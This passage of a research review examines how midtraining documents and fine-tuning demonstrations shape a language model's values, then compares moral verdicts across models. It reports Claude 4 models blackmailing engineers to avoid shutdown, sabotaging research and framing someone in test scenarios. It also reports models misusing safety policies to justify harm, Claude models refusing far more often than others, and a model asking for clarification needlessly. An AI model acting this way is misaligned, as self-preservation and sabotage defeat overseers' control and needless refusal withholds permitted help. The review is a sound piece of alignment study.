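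At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 caught up when the examples included reasoning, and both versions scored close to zero. This is decent evidence that enough good demonstrations can make up for a difference in earlier training, at least on a given test. But when both models score near zero, the test can't detect any remaining difference, and there was only one training run at each size.

The examples that caught up included written reasoning about why the assistant acted as it did, and providing those reasons was much of the documents' purpose. The cheese preferences came without reasons, so 80,000 of them would probably not have had the same effect.

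Reasons seem to help in the documents too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared documents based on five bare rules with documents that also explained the values behind the rules. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify harmful behaviour in 20% of cases. Adding explanations lowered this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length lowered it to 12%.

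Giving a model reasons for its rules may not stop later training from teaching it to break them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded models for breaking rules they had learned earlier. The models learned to break them whether or not their training had included reasons for the rules.

### A clerk with two possible motives

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues is a cleaner test of what happens when demonstrations fit two motives. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter or pick the crew with the lowest total price. The charter requires a crew to have the right skills and not to have worked too often that week. It then favours crews that have had fewer voyages that year, and it contains nothing about price.

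The experiment had four stages:

1. Midtrain a base model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated documents.
2. Fine-tune it on general conversations so that it can act as an assistant.
3. Fine-tune it on 8,192 examples of the clerk's work. In each one, the crew that the charter selects is also the cheapest, and the answer names the crew without giving a reason.
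4. Test it on voyages where the charter and the price favour different crews.

In some versions, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the two motives conflict and the clerk follows one of them. The table shows how the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, behaved after 190 million tokens of midtraining. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining choices went to other crews or were unreadable.

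| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When every example was consistent with both motives, the midtraining documents almost completely determined the outcome. Of two models trained on the same 8,192 examples, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 5%.

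A small number of conflicting examples had a very large effect. The charter model's adherence to its motive fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe both changes as reversals, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice. Midtraining still had some effect in both cases. For instance, after 164 examples that favoured the charter, the profit model followed the charter half as often as the model with unrelated documents did.

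Increasing the documents about the charter from 190 million tokens to a billion did little to prevent the drop. The model still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the 164 profit examples. The drop also occurred in two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Midtraining had no effect on the smallest model, which had 4 billion.

The paper presents this as a weakness of midtraining, which it is for a developer who relies on midtraining, but it is also evidence that separating cases can work. Once 164 examples favour profit, a clerk who always follows the charter is right on only 98% of the data, while one who always picks the cheapest crew is right on all of it. The two motives no longer fit the examples equally well, and the model moved toward the one that fits better. The gap between how often the charter and profit models followed the charter fell from 85 percentage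 points to 13, or to 54 when the 164 examples favoured the charter instead.

A few well-chosen examples can also have much of the effect of a large set of documents. The table below compares models that had only the examples with models that had only the documents.

| Share of choices that followed the charter | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
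| Charter documents, no conflicting examples | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Unrelated documents, 164 examples that favour the charter | 77% | 85% | 65% |

The documents totaled 190 million tokens for the first two models and 50 million for the third. 164 examples did better than the documents on one of the three models and equally well on another.

A developer may not know which motive the conflicting examples favour. Value labels often have error rates far above 2%, and the errors may consistently favour one motive. Conflicting examples can weaken what the model learned in midtraining even when they are balanced. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit, most of the effect of the midtraining documents disappeared, whichever motive those documents described.

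Baines and colleagues also added contrary examples to the agentic misalignment experiment by Li and colleagues, and the effect was milder there. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers went against the principles, the midtrained Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. With the same share of contrary answers but no midtraining, the rate was 65%. The midtrained model lost its whole advantage over the original model only when the share reached 20%. For Qwen3, this happened at about 80%.

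So we can't infer from the clerk's sudden change of motive how readily contrary data overrides earlier training in general. The clerk's task is simple, its answers contain no reasoning, and most of the results come from one training run each. The conversations in the other experiment included reasons, which may have made the principles harder to override.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers also hope that midtraining will teach behaviour that the demonstrations leave out. The midtraining documents include all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but only five of the rules ever affected the choice.

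The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence from 19% to 53% and that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Both models improved, but neither learned these two rules reliably, since even GLM-4.5-Air still broke them about half the time.

Part of the improvement came from worked examples in the documents, such as a memo in which a clerk applies a rule to four named crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. They also removed worked examples of all seven rules from the documents for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and fine-tuned it on the examples that fitted both motives. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% with no charter documents.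 Midtraining therefore seems to work partly by supplying more demonstrations in the form of documents.

A second invented setting shows that more demonstrations can even make models less likely to follow the rules they leave out. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python with eight odd rules. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and left out the other four, such as writing AND in capitals. The table shows how often models followed the undemonstrated rules on problems that called for them.

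| Model | No fine-tuning examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The four undemonstrated rules didn't apply to any code in the examples, so a model that followed all eight rules could have matched the examples perfectly. Yet models followed those four rules less often as they learned from more examples, and quadrupling the data moved them further from the intended rules. Baines and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that a model trained on a thousand programs without the features these rules cover learns that such programs don't have them.

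The training method also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Baines and colleagues used it to train another Gemma model on voyages where the two motives agree. With no written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, and the model mostly picked the cheapest crew. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of voyages had preserved much more of the difference. Both methods used cases that fit either motive equally well, so the cases can't explain why the models ended up with different motives.

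### Knowing the charter without following it

Ideally, a conversation could reveal which motive a model has learned. Baines and colleagues compared two models that had read the same charter documents. The model that had seen only examples that fit both motives followed the charter 90% of the time, while the one that had also seen the 164 profit examples followed it 13% of the time.

Both models took a multiple-choice quiz on the charter and answered questions about how they would choose a crew. They also answered questions about similar decisions elsewhere, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, and general questions about whether to follow a rule or save money. Their answers were nearly the same throughout. Both could recall the charter and endorsed it about equally often, and the difference between them showed only in how they assigned crews to voyages.

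The models trained by reinforcement learning could also reason about the charter without following it. When the researchers let one write out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports the same gap in a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. After early rounds of midtraining meant to give it a list of good traits, the model could name the traits when asked about its values but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

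*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many experimental versions of Claude, those that better remembered their constitution, a document that sets out Claude's intended character, resorted to blackmail less often in a test. The two findings are compatible, though they look like opposites. Those versions had read different amounts and kinds of documents, so their knowledge of the constitution was a reasonable sign of how much they had absorbed. The two clerks had read the same documents and differed only in what they learned afterwards, which a quiz about the documents was unlikely to detect.

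### Demonstrations that include the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* is mainly about fine-tuning data, and it contains the clearest evidence that the content of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

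They began with about 10,000 new scenarios very similar to those in the test. In each one, the assistant could have done something unethical to achieve its goal but didn't. These demonstrations were correct, but they made only a modest difference.

Next, they generated answers to such scenarios with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within society's rules. They removed these instructions before training the model on the answers. The assistant still behaved well, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often, whereas the earlier answers had tended not to address the unethical option.

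| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these sets | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the better-reasoned answers | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% came mostly from the better answers rather than the extra data. When the researchers cut several of the sets to 8,000 conversations each, they got similar results.

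A demonstration in which the assistant could use blackmail but continues its work instead fits many rules. The assistant might have rejected blackmail as wrong, failed to notice the opportunity, or considered another task more urgent. These rules lead to different behaviour when the harmful option is harder to ignore. Fewer of them fit a demonstration in which the assistant explains why blackmail is wrong.

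The last row is perhaps the most important. Its conversations look much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on them still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on either amount of test-like data. More test-like data can therefore improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere as much.

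Two released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, though only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. In situations unlike Sonnet 4.5's training data, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had learned a narrower rule.

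The effect of the good advice depended heavily on how the researchers wrote it. In the final step, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so it isn't certain that the added reasoning made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

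They think the original problem arose because Claude, when acting on its own with tools, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI acting that way. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

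If that is right, changing the earlier expectations should help even if the demonstrations stay the same. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

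Varying existing training conversations by adding descriptions of unnecessary tools and more diverse instructions also produced a small but significant improvement, although the users' requests stayed the same.

### Why OpenAI found so little effect

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on fictional accounts of AIs facing dilemmas. Accounts of AIs that chose well lowered the share of bad choices in multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. After further training that included safety examples, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without these accounts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used documents from that study and reports much weaker results.

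OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. In more realistic chats, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven tests. On one of the other two tests, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the models worked as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. The reasoning training changed their behaviour more than the documents did.

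The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Midtraining documents | Training afterwards | Effect on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues | Fictional AIs facing dilemmas | General and safety examples | Large on multiple-choice questions about similar dilemmas |
| OpenAI | The same | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Small on those questions, mostly absent in chats and agent tasks |
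| Li and colleagues | Explanations of the model's principles | Conversations that follow the same principles | Large on agent tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | The constitution and stories | General chats, in some versions followed by training against harm | Substantial on agent tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | Clerks with one of two motives | Examples that fit both motives, or mostly do | Large until the examples conflict |

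OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Li and colleagues used only 41 million. The kind of document is a more likely reason, because a story about a fictional AI doesn't describe the principles of the model trained on it.

The later training probably matters even more. Li and colleagues got their large effect by following the documents with demonstrations of the same principles, and the documents alone had a much smaller effect. OpenAI's model had no such demonstrations, and it went through extensive training that rewarded only success at reasoning tasks, which a model can achieve whether or not it has absorbed the values in the documents.

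Small details of the method can also determine the result. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from mixed data while it kept harmless habits, such as answering in German. This worked on a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably on related models with 30 and 550 billion. Describing the bad behaviour in the prompt during fine-tuning worked better and needed no midtraining.

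The Gemini 3 Flash experiment combined documents with matching demonstrations in a widely used commercial model, and its results fall in between. Demonstrations helped on all four safety tests. Midtraining helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from demonstrations, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Google DeepMind also ran into the problem that midtraining is meant to solve while teaching the model when to ask for clarification. In the training examples, a user asked an unclear question and the assistant asked what they meant. Each example was reasonable, but they all fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the question is unclear", and the model began to request clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 is.

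## How far models agree on unfamiliar moral cases

The ETHICS dataset was an early way to compare models trained on the same moral verdicts. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on its labels. Besides an ordinary held-out test, the dataset has a Hard Test built by adversarial filtration, which keeps examples that trained models tend to get wrong. The table shows the four models' accuracy on the commonsense part, where guessing would score 50%.

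| Model | Ordinary test | Hard Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large scored within two points of each other on ordinary cases but 12 points apart on hard ones, so they disagreed on at least 12% of the hard cases. ALBERT-xxlarge did worst on the ordinary test but second best on the hard one. RoBERTa-large has the same basic design as BERT-large, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text, so pretraining probably explains much of their gap on the hard cases. The filtering used to select those cases may exaggerate the gap, because it can penalise models that resemble the ones used to pick the examples.

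This comparison varied the model and kept the number of labels fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues thought their 130,000 examples were enough to test what a model had learned about ethics in pretraining, but too few to train it properly in ethics.

A year later, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on a much larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Delphi matched 92.8% of the judgments it had not seen, while GPT-3, which had no such training, matched 60.2%. Delphi could also adjust to small changes in a case. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

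The 1.7 million figure overstates the number of separate judgments, because the Norm Bank contains several versions of many of them. One of its sources, Moral Stories, contributes six versions of each action: the action alone, the action with its situation, and the action with its situation and intention, each as a statement and as a question. The 144,000 examples from this source cover only about 24,000 actions. Extra versions can help a model handle new phrasings, but they add few separating cases.

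*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to Jiang and colleagues, doubts that anyone could show that the Norm Bank is a representative sample of moral situations. It also objects that Delphi's training mixes moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi labels it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is imprudent but hardly immoral. Labels like this fit the rule "people would advise against it" at least as well as they fit any moral rule. The 92.8% also describes a single model, so it doesn't show whether a second model trained on the same judgments would agree with Delphi on unfamiliar cases.

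### The same verdict for different reasons

More recent studies mostly compare finished models from different developers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected new verdicts, with reasons, from people and seven language models on 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

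The reasons matched less well. In one item, someone says that drivers should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers that this doesn't apply because the car is stolen. All three people and all seven models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People named promise-keeping more often than any other moral principle for these items, and the models named it far less often than people did.

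This difference could matter in cases unlike the training data. A model that rejects the driver's excuse because theft is wrong might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing, such as the car being new. But as Machidon and colleagues point out, the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

People also differed a great deal from one another. On the commonsense items, the overlap between the principles two people chose averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 between a person and a model. On the items about excuses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Most of the mismatch between people and models is therefore also found between one person and another. The models' preference for "morally wrong" over "irrelevant" is better evidence of a real difference, because it goes in a consistent direction. Still, all five people had broadly similar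 Central European backgrounds.

### Requests that force a choice between values

Most ETHICS items have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for harder cases. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, and collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, an internet company is considering charging poor rural areas less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower prices as a matter of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Language models scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

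At least two of the 12 models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests (about 73%). On more than 70,000 (about 23%), some models favoured a value that others opposed. A request counts if any pair of models differs, so two models picked at random would differ less often. The researchers also designed the requests to provoke conflict, so the figures are a poor guide to how often models differ in ordinary use.

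Some of the differences were between developers. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and refused up to seven times as often as others, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Models also varied on social equity and business effectiveness, but without a clear pattern by developer.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the written guidelines developers use in training. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's public guidelines. Requests with high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five models to break the guidelines. Many of these requests exposed a conflict between principles, such as between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. Demonstrations based on such guidelines may be consistent with putting either principle first.

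The evidence for this explanation has some weaknesses. The three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately. The values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues also say that pretraining data and other parts of training probably contributed to the differences.

### Dilemmas on which people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a range of human opinion instead of a majority verdict. It used 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had an average of about 32 human verdicts. For each one, the researchers asked each of ten models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

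The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They came close when at least 90% of people agreed, but their error grew as people disagreed more, reaching about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most evenly split dilemmas.

This pattern would appear even if a model always gave the majority's answer. If 95% of people call an act acceptable and the model always does too, it's off by 5 points. If only 55% of people do, it's off by 45. The growing gap therefore shows that the models' answers vary less than people's do, but it doesn't show that the models have unusual values.

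The reasons are better evidence of that. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 6% of people's, while people mentioned inclusivity and child welfare more often than the models did. A model that gives autonomy this much weight could match most people on ordinary cases but differ from them when autonomy conflicts with a value it rarely mentions.

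### One model in six languages

A model can give different verdicts in different languages, even though its training is the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. For one of its benchmarks, speakers of each language supplied the human verdicts, so translation errors can't explain the differences. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

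| Language | Score against native speakers' verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models did best in English, though they should have done about equally well in all six languages if they had absorbed each community's values along with its language. But the low Hindi score may reflect trouble with the task rather than different values, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on yes/no questions with evenly split answers.

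The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a language model classify the explanations given by the most accurate of the 13 models. Those explanations were mostly about consequences in five languages and about duties in Hindi. The measured values of each language's speakers seldom predicted the models' choices, and how much speakers valued care didn't predict them in any language.

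### One model, several verdicts

A model can also give conflicting verdicts within a single language. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The researchers then changed the story or the way they asked for a verdict. They tested the last three changes in the table on a set of 100 unaltered stories.

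| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (share of stories without the same verdict in all three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as friends who take the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| A retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions in the system prompt, the part of the input for standing instructions | 22.5% |
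| Free-form advice instead of a choice of verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again. Retellings changed about three times as many, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered stories found that each kept its original underlying conflict. Unstable verdicts were concentrated in cases without a clear culprit. Across all the changes, the models revised 54% of their verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 9% of their verdicts that the other party was at fault.

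In one such case, a man's girlfriend gets anxious when she drinks caffeine. She asks for a cup of tea, he asks if she's sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four now blamed him.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether material with no bearing on a moral case changes models' answers. They collected 60 short passages and images, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and added them to questions from three moral benchmarks. Unpleasant passages made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action in clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim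 of a hit-and-run.

Adding any passage at all caused most of that drop. Unpleasant passages lowered the figure by at most slightly more than 10 points compared with neutral ones, in any model. Larger models may also be less affected. GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the experiment, and the passages had no statistically significant effect on it on two of the three benchmarks.

### How instability can pass for a difference in values

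Suppose two models each call an act wrong in 60% of its retellings. If each model judges a separate, randomly chosen retelling, their verdicts differ 48% of the time. A single model's verdicts on two randomly chosen retellings also differ 48% of the time, so this disagreement doesn't show that the models have different values.

To separate the two effects, let *p* and *q* be the shares of retellings in which the two models call the act wrong. The chance that they disagree is

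*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The term with the ½ is the average rate at which the models contradict themselves. Only the (*p* − *q*)² term comes from a difference in their tendencies. The table compares the first model, with *p* = 60%, with two others.

| How often the second model calls the act wrong | How often it contradicts itself | How often it disagrees with the first model | Part due to different tendencies |
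| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| 90% | 18% | 42% | 9 points |

The first model disagrees less often with the model that has a different tendency than with the model that shares its tendency. Ranking pairs of models by their raw rate of disagreement can therefore put them in the wrong order.

The same subtraction works with more than two possible verdicts, so we can apply it roughly to the Reddit dilemmas. On average, any two of the four models gave different verdicts on the same text 29% of the time. Two runs of one model on the same text differed about 5.5% of the time, assuming that two of the three runs agreed whenever the runs split. Subtracting this leaves about 24 percentage points, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

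But if a retelling counts as the same case, each model contradicts itself about 24% of the time, and subtracting this leaves only about 5 points of disagreement between models. This figure is probably too low, since it assumes that retellings affect each model's answers independently. If the same details affect all the models' answers similarly, the models will agree more often on any given text, and the subtraction will hide some of the real difference in their tendencies. Even so, much of what looks like a difference in values could be a difference in how models respond to the way someone tells a story.

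The way researchers ask can also make one model look less consistent than another. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions into the system prompt, 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed, compared with 11% of Claude's. Yet GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models on repeated runs of the same prompt, so repeating a prompt is not enough to check whether a verdict is stable.

### Signs of a common structure

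Two recent studies looked inside models for similarities that their answers might not reveal. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization With Value Representations*, examined how models represent 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, and trained each with two methods, one based on preferences and one on demonstrations. They then compared the models in three steps:

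1. For each value, take the model's average internal activity on answers that support the value and subtract its average activity on answers that oppose it. The result is a direction that represents the value in that model.
2. Measure how similar the directions are for each of the 2,145 pairs of values.
3. Check whether the same pairs are similar in other models.

The rank correlation between two models' similarity patterns ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and averaged 0.84. It averaged about 0.87 between Olmo and Qwen models of about the same size trained with the same method, and about 0.86 between versions of the same base model trained with different methods. Changing the model family therefore made no more difference than changing the training method.

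This is good evidence that separately developed models organise values in similar ways. Some of the similarity may come from the example answers, since an answer that shows honesty resembles one that shows transparency whichever model processes it. Organising values similarly also doesn't determine which value takes priority when they conflict. Two models can both represent honesty as close to transparency but disagree about whether to be honest when the truth would hurt someone.

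Liu and colleagues also measured how training a model on one value changed its choices in conflicts that involved other values. The similarity between two values predicted these changes only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training a model on honesty can affect its kindness differently from how training it on kindness affects its honesty.

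In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce moral verdicts. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in 14 versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They then copied one head's output for one phrase into the model's processing of the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, they picked out ten heads that changed moral verdicts.

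They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs that differed either morally or in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. In all 14 models, the ten heads also contributed to the non-moral judgments. When the prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs. Without it, their share on moral pairs was about 10% smaller. The heads also mattered for longer cases. Removing them erased 37% to 39% of the difference in how models treated acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, while removing ten random heads erased 1% to 3%.

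The models seem to use many of the same attention heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. They usually named the right standard when asked, so they don't seem to confuse the three. We can't tell from this whether they follow the harm rule or the norm rule, because the heads responded both to breaches of manners, which usually harm nobody, and to phrases in which something bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue. The 14 models are seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from three developers, so they don't provide 14 independent findings.

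### Shared concepts or shared errors?

Results like these support an argument for optimism about value labels. In pretraining, a model has to predict novels, court reports, advice columns and many other kinds of text. Concepts such as harm, fairness and promising help with all of these, while an odd rule that happens to fit one set of labels helps with hardly anything else. With enough text, models of different designs should therefore form similar concepts, and fine-tuning on value labels would only have to select among them. There would then be few rules that a model might realistically learn from the labels, even if an enormous number fit them.

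Farid and colleagues found some further support by searching the training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched the training data word for word, and the matches for different languages came from different collections of documents. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from different training evidence. But a search for exact phrases will mostly find text in the language of the answer, even if the model learned the idea from text in another language. All the answers also came from one network, so they can't show that separately trained networks converge.

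Even if models share the same concepts, the labels may not determine which concept a model applies. The concepts of harm and norm-breaking both help predict text, so a well-trained model probably has both. For instance, two of the clerk models that Baines and colleagues trained had learned the charter about equally well, but only one usually followed it.

Another reply is that models may agree because they learned the same mistakes from the same data. The study by Machidon and colleagues allows a rough check. Each of its three leading models departed from the majority verdict on about 11.4% of items. If these departures were independent, two models would agree on about 80% of items. Pairs of models agreed on 91%, so both departed from the majority on about 7%. When one model differed from the majority, another also did about 60% of the time.

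When the models depart together from the majority verdict, they may sometimes have the better answer, since that verdict came from only three people. In one item where it's hard to say who is right, a salesman says he deserves good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, while the three leading models and both Gemma models did not.

The Reddit dilemmas also suggest that models share many of their departures from human opinion. Russo and colleagues pooled the verdicts of their ten models, which should cancel out errors that differ between models. The pooled verdicts differed from human opinion by 22 points on average, compared with 25 for the best single models. Including weaker models may have limited the gain, but we would expect a gain this small if the models mostly err in the same direction, as ensembles of reward models did when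 they favoured lists.

Models may share errors because of the Reddit forum. Language models train on large amounts of Reddit text, and material from the forum is also in the Norm Bank and several of the tests described above. Russo and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas and kept only the 7.2% that a language model never recognised as coming from the forum. This makes it less likely that the models remembered the posts. But it can't remove general attitudes the models learned from the forum, and two models with the same attitudes would agree on new dilemmas too.

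### What each comparison held fixed

A study would have to vary the number of value labels and hold the rest of the training fixed to measure the effect of adding labels. It would also have to compare models with equal accuracy on ordinary cases to test whether models that fit the labels equally well diverge on unfamiliar ones. The table shows how closely each study met these conditions.

| Study | Comparison | Same training data? | Equal accuracy? |
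| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Four models on ordinary and hard cases | Same labels, different pretraining | Nearly, for some pairs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Delphi and GPT-3 | No | No |
| Machidon and colleagues | Seven finished models and people | No | Nearly, for the three leading models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twelve finished models | No | Not matched |
| Russo and colleagues | Ten finished models and people | No | No |
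| Farid and colleagues | Each of 13 models in six languages | Yes, within each model | No, usually highest in English |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Each of four models under changes to story or prompt | Yes, within each model | Not matched |
| Shaw and colleagues | Each model with and without distractors | Yes, within each model | Not matched |
| Liu and colleagues | Four base models, two training methods | Same fine-tuning data for each method, different pretraining across families | Not matched |
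| Liga and colleagues | Fourteen finished models | No | Not matched |

None of these comparisons varied only the number of value labels. When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagree about fair prices, the cause could be their pretraining text, their developers' guidelines, the people who labelled their data or the amount of that data. The comparisons between finished models also cannot show whether more labels would have brought any of them closer together.

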